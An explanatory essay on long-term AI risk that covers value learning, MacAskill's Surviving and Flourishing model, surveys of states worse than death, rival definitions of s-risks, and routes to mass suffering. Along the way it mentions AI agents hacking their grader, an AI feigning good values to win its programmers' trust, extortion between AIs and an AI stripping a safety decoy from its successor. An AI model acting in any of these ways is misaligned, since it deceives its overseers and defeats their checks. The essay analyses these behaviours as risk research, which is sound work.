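Yudkowsky developed his argument before anyone had trained large language models on human text. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he imagined developers showing an AI examples of smiling people, labelled as good. At first it makes people smile and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with molecular smiley-faces. Today's models can explain why a smiley-face isn't a happy person, and they learned this without anybody writing out a definition of happiness.

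This removes the worry that people would have to specify their values by hand. It doesn't refute Arbital's thesis, which is only that no simple goal written directly into an AI would be good enough. Arbital leaves open whether an AI could learn values from people. The argument also didn't depend on the AI being ignorant of human values. A paperclip maximiser could understand human ethics thoroughly and still pursue only paperclips. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was cheating.

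Good answers to moral questions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Arbital warns that an AI might give them to gain its programmers' trust. Good behaviour is similarly limited evidence, since the AI in the smiley-face story behaves well as long as it lacks the power to do otherwise.

Pressman thinks the models are evidence against the more alien possibilities. Networks trained separately on different data come to represent the world in similar ways, which he takes as a sign that they are less strange than Yudkowsky expected. He doubts that the first human-level AIs will be paperclip maximisers. But he notes that two systems that represent the world in the same way can pursue different goals. He also worries about models that learn to plan far ahead mainly by solving problems in mathematics and science, because that training does not reward kindness.

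Language models are evidence about how far an AI's goals might differ from ours. We can't use them to determine how much value would be lost if the difference were small, because that is a question about what is valuable. Nobody yet knows whether language models are conscious. Their own reports don't settle it, since they learned to talk about experience from people who have it.

### A scale in place of a yes-or-no test

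"Value extinction" is a poor label for a future that is 7 per cent or 70 per cent as good as it might have been. MacAskill replaces the category with a scale on which extinction scores 0 and the "best feasible" future scores 100 per cent. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future might go.

Gambles determine the scores of futures between extinction and the best feasible future. A future scores 10 per cent if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Someone can score a future this way without first settling what makes it good, but they have to be willing to compare gambles with such high stakes.

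MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing. Flourishing is the average score of the future if we get through it. In his example, Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
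| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8 points | |
| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Perfect the future if we survive | 80% | 100% | 80 points | 72 points |

Making survival certain would gain 2 points. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would gain the same amount, and raising it to 100 per cent would gain 36 times as much.

If *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing, perfecting the future would add *S*(1 − *F*) and guaranteeing survival would add *F*(1 − *S*). The first gain is larger whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The ratio of the first gain to the second is very sensitive to the inputs. It is 9,801 when *S* is 99 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent, but 1.9 when *S* is 65 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent.

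According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill once put Flourishing below 1 per cent, then close to 10 per cent, and settled on 5 to 10 per cent. If Surviving is 80 per cent, the ratio is 396 when Flourishing is 1 per cent and 76 when it is 5 per cent. He became more hopeful because people can deliberately pursue an outcome that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

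Value extinction counts as a failure to survive in this scheme, even if people are still alive. MacAskill and Trammell set the threshold at a score within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They admit that, awkwardly, some AI takeovers therefore count as failures of Surviving and others only as low Flourishing. Pressman's successor species would count as survival, even though every human would be dead.

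However, his 70 per cent can't be placed on the scale as it stands, because percentages of value are comparable only if they share the same top and bottom. His figure compares the successors' future with the one humans would have achieved, not with the best feasible future. If a human future scores 10 points, the successors' future scores 7.

Futures that sound wonderful can also fall below the line near zero. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace around one star. On a view that puts no upper limit on value, its illustrative score is 0.01 per cent, because nearly all the universe's resources go unused. A permanent version would fall below the line, along with the paperclips. On a view with an upper limit, the same utopia scores 80 per cent. Anyone who uses the scale should therefore say whether their view puts an upper limit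 on value.

### Objections to the numbers

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill's summary of the series, thought he put the risk of disaster below 10 per cent. The commenter called that far too optimistic and argued that people grow more pessimistic the longer they work on AI alignment. MacAskill replied that his example assumes a 20 per cent risk, and that perfecting the future would gain more than removing the risk as long as existential risk this century is below 90 per cent, given a Flourishing of 10 per cent. That is right, but the size of the result still depends on the risk. At a 5 per cent chance of survival, removing the risk would gain 9.5 points and perfecting the future only 4.5.

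The same commenter largely accepted this but doubted that the two factors are separate. In the commenter's view, if developers solve alignment, humanity probably gets a near-perfect future, and if they don't, everyone dies. Flourishing is then already high, and nearly all the gain comes from surviving. MacAskill and Trammell think the factors are linked differently. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a Flourishing of 1 per cent. The averages are still 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent Flourishing. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they are in the badly run world, so the average Flourishing of the future they save is only 1.9 per cent.

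Neither gain measures what people could achieve. The 72 points show how much value is missing, but nobody knows how to raise Flourishing to 100 per cent, and MacAskill says the strongest argument against his position is that such work may not be tractable.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to the toy model in which factors multiply. It suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10^-20 of a near-best one, which would make Flourishing overwhelmingly important. But adding factors also lowers the value of the best feasible future in the model. With five factors, the best feasible future scores about 0.48 and the average future about 0.03, or roughly 6.5 per cent as much. The post's more serious objection is that the model cannot represent a future worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to a negative number.

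MacAskill counts s-risks as failures of Flourishing, since sentient life continues in them. He and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive on average, and he says he is concerned mainly with making good futures better. But the average can be positive even if some futures are terrible. Suppose that the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and that survival brings a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 20 points and a 10 per cent chance of one worth minus 80. Flourishing is then 10 per cent (18 − 8). Raising only the terrible futures to zero would increase it to 18 per cent and gain 6.4 points overall, more than three times the gain from removing every risk of extinction.

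The result also depends on how far below zero a future's value can fall. Forethought gives the best feasible future a score of 1. It gives the worst a score of −1 on some moral views, and −10,000 on a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. On that last view, a one in 100,000 chance of the worst future would cancel out a Flourishing of 10 per cent, making survival worth no more than extinction.

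## Placing outcomes worse than extinction

A future can score below zero only if some of the lives in it are worse than no life at all. The analogy that Sotala and Gloor use to justify the hellish column has two steps:

1. Some conditions are worse than death for the person in them.
2. A civilisation could exist in which most people spend most of their lives in such conditions.

If both steps hold, some outcomes are worse than extinction. The first step is partly a medical question, and researchers have asked patients about it. The second depends on whether anything could bring about such a civilisation.

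The analogy between "worse than death" and "worse than extinction" has a gap, because the first compares living on with dying now, while the second compares whole lives with no lives. Someone who is happy for seventy years and spends the last month in agony may reasonably wish to die sooner, but has still had a good life. A civilisation whose members all died that way would not be worse than an empty planet. The analogy therefore needs lives that are bad overall, and evidence about bad endings only partly establishes that such lives are possible.

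### What hospital patients said

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, all were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated ten conditions on a five-point scale: worse than death, neither better nor worse, a little better, somewhat better or much better. Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) gives rounded figures for the six conditions that most patients thought at least as bad as death.

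| Condition | Share who rated it equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | About 70% |
| Needing a breathing machine to live | About 70% |
| Being unable to get out of bed | About 70% |
| Being confused all the time | About 60% |
| Needing a feeding tube to live | About 55% |
| Needing care around the clock | More than 50% |

The other four conditions worried them less. Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* reports that fewer than 5 per cent thought being in a wheelchair was worse than death. More than three-quarters thought being at home all day, or in moderate pain all the time, was better than death, and just over half thought the same of living in a nursing home.

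Sotala and Gloor cite this survey for the claim that most patients considered incontinence, a feeding tube and being bedbound worse than death. This seems right only for incontinence. According to Live Science, more than half rated incontinence and the breathing machine as worse than death, but the majorities for the other four conditions include patients who rated them as equally bad. On the grid, "as bad as death" belongs in the terminal column and only "worse than death" in the hellish one, so percentages that combine the two ratings overstate the evidence for the new column.

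The patients' answers also don't match how much pain each condition involves. Moderate pain was the only painful condition on the list, and most patients would have accepted it. Catherine Auriemma and her colleagues later interviewed 29 seriously ill older adults living at home. SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022), a journal's podcast, reports that the most common features of states equal to or worse than death were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. Patients can dread a condition for its effect on their dignity or their families, even if it involves little of the severe suffering that defines an s-risk.

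### Health scales that go below zero

Health economists have a finer scale than the five answers in Rubin's survey. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, covers five aspects of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, which gives 3,125 possible states. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from the health economics society ISPOR, explains that a "value set" turns each state into a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state equivalent to death.

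The newest British value set puts the worst state at −0.567. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* describes how researchers obtained it. They interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, and each adult valued ten states by a method called time trade-off. The usual version of this method works as follows:

- For a state better than death, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An answer of six years gives a value of 0.6.
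- For a state worse than death, they imagine ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and say how many healthy years alone would be just as good. An answer of *x* years gives a value of (*x* − 10)/10.

A value of −0.567 corresponds to an answer of 4.33 years, meaning that a typical respondent would give up 5.67 healthy years to avoid ten years in the worst state. NICE, which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service, multiplies such values by years of life. It confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Under them, two extra years in the worst state would count as a loss of 1.13 healthy years.

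The number of states valued below zero depends on who answers and how researchers ask. *Does context matter?* compares Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom. When respondents had no background scenario, 15.5 per cent of states came out worse than death in Australia, 5.3 per cent in Ireland and 12.2 per cent in the UK. When they imagined having three months to live and little support, the shares for the same states rose to 32.5, 14.7 and 24.6 per cent.

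The scale also can't go below −1, because nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years on offer. A person who would give up a century of good life to avoid ten years of torture would get the same score as one who would give up exactly ten years. Health scales can therefore show that people consider some states worse than death, but not how much worse the worst conditions might be.

### How much the forecasts support

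Nearly all these ratings are forecasts. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin notes that most of her patients were not in the conditions they rated. She cautions that people who think about a single problem, such as incontinence, tend to overlook everything else in their lives. They are also poor at predicting their own feelings, and may adapt to things they once thought they could not bear.

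Other research suggests that both problems are serious. Daily Briefing describes a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would refuse medical treatment that prolonged a life of low quality. Dying people whose quality of life was already low almost unanimously said they would use any treatment available, even for a few more days. Opinions also change without such experience. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports two rounds of interviews about seven conditions. For coma, loss of reason or memory, inability to communicate, and uncontrollable chronic pain, between a quarter and a third of those who first rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death.

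*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients*, which concerns people who have permanently lost their mental capacities, warns that someone who calls a state worse than death may mean only that it is horrific, not that they would rather be dead.

Sotala and Gloor concede that the ratings are prospective and point to voluntary euthanasia as firmer evidence. In several countries that allow it, people with various conditions have chosen to die rather than continue living. These people know what their condition is like, but they are a small, self-selected group, and they may have chosen death partly because of how they expected their illness to develop.

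The first step of the argument still holds, because it requires only that *some* condition is worse than death. Adaptation may explain why people misjudge incontinence, but it is hard to believe they are also wrong to think torture without rescue is worse than death. The surveys give much less support to the second step, because they concern ill people near the end of long lives, who have doctors and families and can usually refuse treatment. A hellish civilisation would contain people born into misery with no way out. Adaptation might make their lives better than outsiders expected, but nobody knows whether simulated minds would adapt as human minds do, and whoever ran the simulation could presumably remove that ability.

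Factory farming is a closer parallel to a whole civilisation in that condition. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk by a researcher who then worked on preventing s-risks, observes that people commonly think a chicken in a battery cage has a life so bad that it would be better not to create it. That judgement is about the whole life, not just its ending, and it applies to nearly every member of a vast population that others created for their own purposes. But it is made by outsiders, because chickens can't tell us whether they find their lives worth living. The case for step two therefore rests on an analogy with animals and on theory about future technology, and hardly at all on what patients have said.

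### Three kinds of suffering outcome

An outcome can be worse than extinction without being hellish for everyone. Sotala and Gloor show this by scoring a predominantly happy life as +1, a predominantly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, which is lower than the 0 of an empty world. They use this count to define two of their three categories.

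| Outcome | Test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | A fraction of the population suffers hellishly, and their suffering far exceeds all of Earth's past suffering | Some point in time |
| Net suffering | More people have predominantly unhappy lives than predominantly happy ones | Some point in time |
| Pan-generational net suffering | The same comparison, summed over everyone who will ever live | All of time |

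An outcome can belong to more than one category. Sotala and Gloor replaced Bostrom's "global" with "net" so that nobody would assume the outcome was limited to one planet.

Suppose a civilisation has 10^20 members, each either happy or miserable. This is a small number for this field, since Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. The table shows three versions of the civilisation's history, the third of which continues the second.

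| Version | Unhappy lives | Happy lives | Count | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the 10^20 suffer hellishly | 10^18 | 9.9 × 10^19 | +9.8 × 10^19 | Astronomical, not net |
| 60% suffer hellishly | 6 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^19 | −2 × 10^19 | Astronomical and net |
| 60% suffer hellishly, then 10^22 later people live, of whom 1% do | 1.6 × 10^20 | 9.94 × 10^21 | +9.78 × 10^21 | Astronomical and net in the first period, not pan-generational net |

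The victims in the first version outnumber the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived by ten million to one, yet its count is close to the best possible. The second version would also be a pan-generational net outcome if history stopped there. A later population about a fifth the size of the first, with only 1 per cent of its members in misery, would be enough to make the total positive.

The number of victims rises from 6 × 10^19 in the second version to 1.6 × 10^20 in the third. The later centuries add more miserable people than the bad period had, but they add far more happy ones, so the balance improves. "No longer pan-generational net" therefore doesn't mean "less suffering". Sotala and Gloor say that most value systems would still want to avoid a net suffering outcome, though some might accept it for the sake of many more happy lives later. Subtracting miserable people from happy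 ones assumes that happiness can make up for suffering, which is a moral question.

The three categories leave out one combination, astronomical suffering summed over all generations, which Sotala and Gloor mention in a footnote. A small, miserable minority that persisted forever would be an example. Their scheme gives it the same label as a minority that suffers for one year, so the duration has to be stated beside the label here too.

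### What the count misses

Giving every unhappy life a score of −1 ignores how unhappy each one is. Suppose there were two towns of a hundred people, and each life could be measured on a scale from −1 for torture to +1 for bliss.

| | Lives | Head count | Total on the finer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 51 slightly unhappy (−0.1), 49 blissful (+1) | −2 | +43.9 |
| Second town | 49 tortured (−1), 51 slightly happy (+0.1) | +2 | −43.9 |

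By head count, the first town is a net suffering outcome and the second is not, though almost anyone would say the reverse. The hellish column has a similar problem, since it covers everything from lives barely worse than death to endless torture. A "predominantly unhappy" life might not even belong there, because many people whose lives contain more misery than joy still prefer to go on living. For any outcome near the dividing line, describing the typical bad life is more useful than stating whether bad lives outnumber good ones.

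Net suffering and astronomical suffering can also be confused when the population is small. If a million people survive a disaster and 600,000 of them are miserable, the result is a net suffering outcome because they are the majority. But it is not astronomical, and so not an s-risk, because it involves far less suffering than Earth's history. Writers who use "net" or "astronomical" should be able to say whether they have estimated the proportion of suffering or the total amount.

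The count also depends on how long each life lasts. Imagine a settlement that always has 60 happy members, who live for a hundred years, and 40 miserable ones, who live for ten. The happy are in the majority at every moment, so it is never a net suffering outcome. But over a century the settlement contains 60 happy lives and 400 miserable ones, so it would be a pan-generational net suffering outcome if it continued this way, even though the happy live 6,000 years in total and the miserable only 4,000.

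This matters for simulated minds because whoever runs them could start and delete them at will, and could run them at different speeds. Daniel gives the example of an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man wants Greta, an uploaded human mind, to work as a virtual butler. He speeds up her time, and she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. A snapshot of the population at one moment would count her once, the same as a person who had lived through only those seconds. Counting the years each mind experiences avoids the distortions caused by differences in speed and by starting and deleting minds.

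Finally, the amount of "all suffering that has existed on Earth so far" is unknown and depends on whose suffering counts. If only humans count, the 10^18 victims in the first version of the example outnumber everyone in history by ten million to one. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites figures of at least 10 billion farmed land animals killed a year from 1970, rising to about 70 billion a year by 2020. If the rise was steady, people killed about two trillion of these animals in fifty years, and the victims in the example outnumber them by only 500,000 to one.

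If insects are counted, the outcome might no longer vastly exceed past suffering. A common estimate is that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Insects have existed for some 400 million years, so even with one generation a year there have been more than 10^27 of them. If each had suffered a billionth as much as one person in a hellish life, their suffering would equal that of the 10^18 victims. Nobody knows whether insects suffer, so two people can agree on every detail of a future and still disagree about whether its suffering is astronomical. Giving the number of victims and saying which species the comparison includes would avoid this confusion.

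### Rival definitions of an s-risk

A second weakness of the phrase "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far" is that it can apply to a near-utopia. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, described this problem in the forum thread *Longtermism which doesn't care about extinction*. A tiny proportion of the population is still an enormous number of people if a civilisation uses most of the stars in many galaxies. If one person in a hundred billion had a headache each year, the headaches alone could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The definition Shulman was quoting would class this civilisation as an s-risk, along with a universe in which everyone is tortured all the time.

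Shulman compared the definition of s-risk with Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is relative to humanity's potential. If existential risk were defined the way s-risk is, it would include any loss much larger than all the good on Earth so far. Settling one star fewer out of 10^20 would then be a disaster in the same class as extinction. He called such losses "nano-x-risks" and thought that nobody should give them attention comparable to extinction.

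Sotala and Gloor's version of the definition requires *severe* suffering, which rules out the headaches but doesn't answer the objection, because one can replace each headache with a case of torture. If one person in a hundred billion were tortured, the outcome would be dreadful but still tiny compared with a future in which one person in a hundred was. A commenter with a suffering-focused view replied, much as Althaus and Gloor had argued, that the definition of existential risk is just as frustrating because it lumps extinction together with permanent dystopia.

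The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on s-risks, later redefined them as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni explains that this expectation is a probability-weighted average over possible futures and includes only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. In a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Lukas Gloor gave two reasons for the change. Calling a utopia with occasional headaches an s-risk suggested to readers that somebody ought to prevent the utopia. The old definition also made s-risks in general seem unimportant, since it covered events that even people who care mostly about suffering would not prioritise.

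The new definition handles Shulman's case well, but it makes an event's status as an s-risk depend on forecasts of other dangers. Suppose an event would give 10^18 people hellish lives, and the only other serious danger is a 1 per cent chance of 10^20 such lives. The expected number from that danger is also 10^18, so the event is plainly significant. If researchers then discover a 1 per cent chance of 10^30 hellish lives, the expected number rises to 10^28, which is ten billion times the number in the event. The event is then no longer an s-risk, although nothing has changed for its victims. The definition is useful for deciding what to work on, but using it to place outcomes on a grid repeats the mistake of making an outcome's cell depend on probability.

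Yudkowsky's term "hyperexistential risk" uses a third standard. It covers any advanced AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He treats that outcome as the zero point, so the definition requires a judgement about whether the whole outcome is worse than nothing, but no minimum number of victims and no estimate of past or future suffering. Four cases show that the definitions classify extreme outcomes the same way but differ on many of those in between.

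| Case | Severe suffering far beyond Earth's past | Significant relative to expected suffering | Worse than a universe of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast near-utopia, one person in 100 billion tortured | Yes | No, on most forecasts | No, unless no happiness can outweigh torture |
| An AI keeps a million people, 600,000 of them in agony | No | No | Probably yes |
| A quarter of the universe suffers and the rest is happy | Yes | Probably yes | Depends on the moral view |
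| Nearly everyone in the universe is tortured | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probability for "s-risk" could refer to any of the three columns, and the first is by far the easiest to satisfy in a future that spans many galaxies. A forecaster who gives a high probability may be predicting only that the future will be large and imperfect.

### Whether every s-risk is an existential risk

Daniel introduced s-risks in 2017 as the worst subclass of existential risks. He placed them in the top right-hand corner of Bostrom's grid, beyond extinction in both scope and severity, because they would threaten all sentient life in the universe and would create things of negative value as well as removing everything good. That placement fits a universal hell, but many s-risks lie outside that corner, because his definition requires only suffering that vastly exceeds Earth's past suffering. A large civilisation in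 which 1 per cent of the population is miserable would meet it.

In a passage they updated in 2019, Daniel and his colleagues allow for an exception. A quarter of the universe could be filled with suffering and three-quarters with happiness. The suffering would be astronomical by any standard. Whether the outcome would also be an existential catastrophe depends on whether it destroys humanity's potential, and there are at least three ways to answer that question.

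Suppose three-quarters of the universe is happy and one-quarter is suffering. If one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, this universe has half the value of one that is happy throughout (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). Losing half the value might or might not count as "drastic". But if the suffering was an unavoidable part of the best future anyone could have brought about, humanity has reached its full potential. If each unit of suffering weighs three times as much as a unit of happiness, the total is zero and the outcome is as bad as extinction. With any greater weight, the outcome is worse than extinction and is certainly an existential catastrophe.

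The result also depends on how one defines an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes definitions based on lost potential from definitions based on lost expected value. Suppose people expected a future worth only 10 per cent of the best one but got Daniel's universe, worth 50 per cent on the equal weighting. Half of the potential is lost, but the expected value has risen fivefold, so the outcome is not a catastrophe under the second kind of definition, despite the immense suffering it contains.

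An s-risk may also not be existential if the suffering is temporary. Existential catastrophes are permanent, while an astronomical suffering outcome needs to exist only "at some point in time". In the third version of the worked example, most of 10^20 people suffer, but a far larger and mostly happy population follows. The potential of later generations survives the bad period. One could still call that history an existential catastrophe, but only by holding that nothing afterwards could make up for the suffering.

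*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* therefore draws suffering catastrophes and existential catastrophes as partly overlapping circles. Extinction without later suffering is only an existential catastrophe. If an AI kills everyone and then runs huge numbers of suffering simulations, the outcome belongs in the overlap, as does a permanent dystopia full of misery. Whether Daniel's universe belongs in the overlap or the suffering-only region depends on one's moral view. On a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of removing nearly all suffering might count as an existential catastrophe, which would leave the suffering-only region almost empty.

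Treating s-risks and existential risks as overlapping categories fits their definitions better than treating s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Sotala and Gloor call futures of negative value the worst category of existential risks. This is right for a future that is permanently worse than nothing when a good one was possible, but some outcomes that meet their definition of an s-risk are not existential risks. For example, torturing 10^18 minds for a thousand years and then stopping would be an s-risk, but someone who looks for s-risks only among existential risks would miss it.

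## Checking how superintelligent AI could cause mass suffering

A future should be classified as hellish only if something could plausibly cause it. Researchers have proposed five main causes: workers that learn through pain, simulations of conscious minds, threats between powerful agents, cruelty by people with unlimited power, and goals that nearly match human values. To check one of these causes, it helps to write out the steps by which it would lead to suffering, find the step with the least support, and ask how much suffering would remain if that step failed.

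The number of victims is rarely the doubtful part of a proposed route to mass suffering, since even a tiny fraction of the minds that one star could support would outnumber everyone who has ever lived. Nearly all the victims would be digital minds, so every route also assumes that such minds can suffer.

### Workers that learn through pain

Sotala and Gloor call this route "suffering subroutines". It has four steps:

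1. A superintelligence with a large project creates vast numbers of robots or programs to do the work.
2. The workers have to learn from mistakes. Pain does this job in animals, and may be the simplest thing that can.
3. The AI therefore gives its workers something that functions like pain, and they feel it.
4. Nothing in the AI's goal counts their suffering as a cost, so it lasts as long as the project does.

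The second step has the least support. Evolution could only modify the animals it already had, while a superintelligence could design workers from scratch. It might use an error signal that nobody feels, or what the philosopher David Pearce calls "gradients of bliss", in which a worker moves between greater and lesser pleasure and never suffers. But painless workers would be harder to design if some theories of suffering are right. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes Hyvärinen's view that suffering is frustration at failing to reach a goal for lack of resources. If he is right, any worker with a goal and limited resources will sometimes suffer.

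The severity of the outcome depends on whether the workers also feel pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. If an AI needed its workers to be obedient, fear would be more useful to it than joy. The result could then be a net suffering outcome, and a pan-generational one if nothing better ever followed.

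Even an AI that cared about suffering might accept it. Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. Suppose a superintelligence takes this estimate literally and wants only the largest surplus of happiness over suffering. If designing robot workers that feel no pain took an extra month, about 2.6 × 10^20 potential lives would be lost. If the AI gave one miserable robot the same weight as one happy life, it would create 10^20 miserable robots rather than wait.

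### Simulations of conscious minds

An AI could commit mind crime just by running simulations to learn about the world. To understand human psychology, it might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through various situations and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent aliens arise. Sotala and Gloor point out that this could repeat the suffering of wild animals. If a simulation included every animal's experience, it would contain about as much suffering as Earth's history so far, and each further run would add as much again.

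The argument that an AI's simulations could cause mass suffering assumes that useful simulations must be detailed enough for the simulated minds to feel something. More detail takes more computing power, so an AI has reason to use the least detailed model that can answer its question. Language models already predict much of what people write without simulating anyone's brain neuron by neuron. This objection is persuasive for predictions about elections or negotiations, but weaker for research on how minds evolve, because a less detailed model might leave out what the AI is studying.

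An AI could also stop running simulations once it had its answer. Mind crime of this kind would then cause astronomical suffering only for a limited time, unless the AI kept running them to remove its remaining uncertainty.

### Threats between powerful agents

Extortion is different because the suffering is deliberate. If two powerful agents want the same resources and only one cares about suffering, the other could threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless its rival gives way. If the rival refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat so that others will believe its later threats. It would choose whatever its target most wants to prevent, so even a brief conflict could produce extreme suffering.

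Threats can cause suffering by this route only if some of them fail, because a threat that always succeeds is never carried out. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent may face threats even if it never gives in. Nobody gains by threatening an agent known never to give in, but the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected a different policy.

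DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives an example of how better technology for making binding promises could cause such failures between capable AIs. Each AI can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before they see the other's commitment. Together they demand 120 per cent of the resource, and neither successor can back down.

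The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is a surrogate goal, where an AI that cares about suffering designs its successor to care slightly more about something harmless, such as the destruction of worthless tokens, than about suffering. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then does best to threaten the tokens. The successor concedes exactly as much as it would have without the surrogate goal, but nobody suffers if the threat is carried out.

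Another example is an agreement that, if bargaining fails, both sides will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This helps only if the simulated soldiers feel nothing, since otherwise the simulation would itself be mind crime.

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will usually find such arrangements on their own, but worries that early mistakes could rule them out. An agent that expects conflict to do little damage might demand more, and its rival might refuse the arrangement for that reason. As a precaution, developers might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but the AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. This work is still mostly theoretical, and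 the Center's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* (2026) estimates that it occupies about two and a half full-time posts in total.

### People with unlimited power

An AI that does exactly what people ask could also produce a hellish outcome. Sotala and Gloor imagine creators who instruct the first superintelligence to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million wanted to torture others, about 8,000 of eight billion planets would belong to torturers. With enough digital victims on each, this would be an astronomical suffering outcome. It probably wouldn't be a net suffering outcome, because most owners would presumably treat their planets' inhabitants decently.

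If all power were concentrated in one person chosen at random, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that a torturer controlled the whole universe. But rulers aren't chosen at random, and cruelty might help them gain power. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* therefore treats the relative power of sadism, rather than the number of sadists, as the factor to reduce.

This route to mass suffering depends on nobody banning torture. A superintelligence able to hand out planets could presumably enforce a ban, but many people already want criminals to suffer severely, and they might exempt endless punishment. Others might cause suffering unintentionally. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If future opponents were conscious, the victims would far outnumber the players, who might not know they were hurting anyone.

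### Goals that are nearly right

Sotala and Gloor call their last route "flawed realisation", a term they take from Bostrom but use more narrowly. They mean a superintelligence whose goal mostly matches human values but contains a flaw that drastically changes the result. Bostrom's class includes futures in which nobody suffers, such as a rich civilisation of unconscious machines.

One way a superintelligent AI could cause mass suffering is by learning the wrong values from history. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from human records might give such views too much weight, or pick up people's readiness to celebrate cruelty. It would then build something like a utopia in which certain kinds of suffering were compulsory.

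Another possible flaw is a reversed sign in the AI's goal. Let *V* be a complete and accurate measure of what humans value, with a utopia at +100, an empty universe at 0 and the worst possible hell at −100. An AI that maximises *V* creates the utopia. If a bug or a damaged memory chip makes it maximise −*V*, the hell scores +100, and the AI creates that instead. The reversed AI is dangerous because *V* accurately captures what people dread. A paperclip maximiser with the same fault would just avoid making paperclips.

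Yudkowsky makes this near-miss argument in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He adds that extortionists could also use an AI's full representation of *V* to find the threat that would work best against it. The reversal has already happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers described a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while they were training a language model on human ratings. They had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so with the sign flipped, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

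Yudkowsky rejects the simple fix of adding a decoy to the AI's goal, such as a rule that the worst possible event is for a particular meaningless number to appear on a piece of paper. If the goal were reversed, the AI would then cover the universe in harmless paper. But a clever AI would notice that the event could only happen because its goal mentions it. The easiest way to prevent the event would be to leave the decoy out of its successor, which would remove the protection. A decoy event that already happens occasionally for other reasons might survive, but it would need enough weight to attract a reversed AI and little enough that a working AI didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

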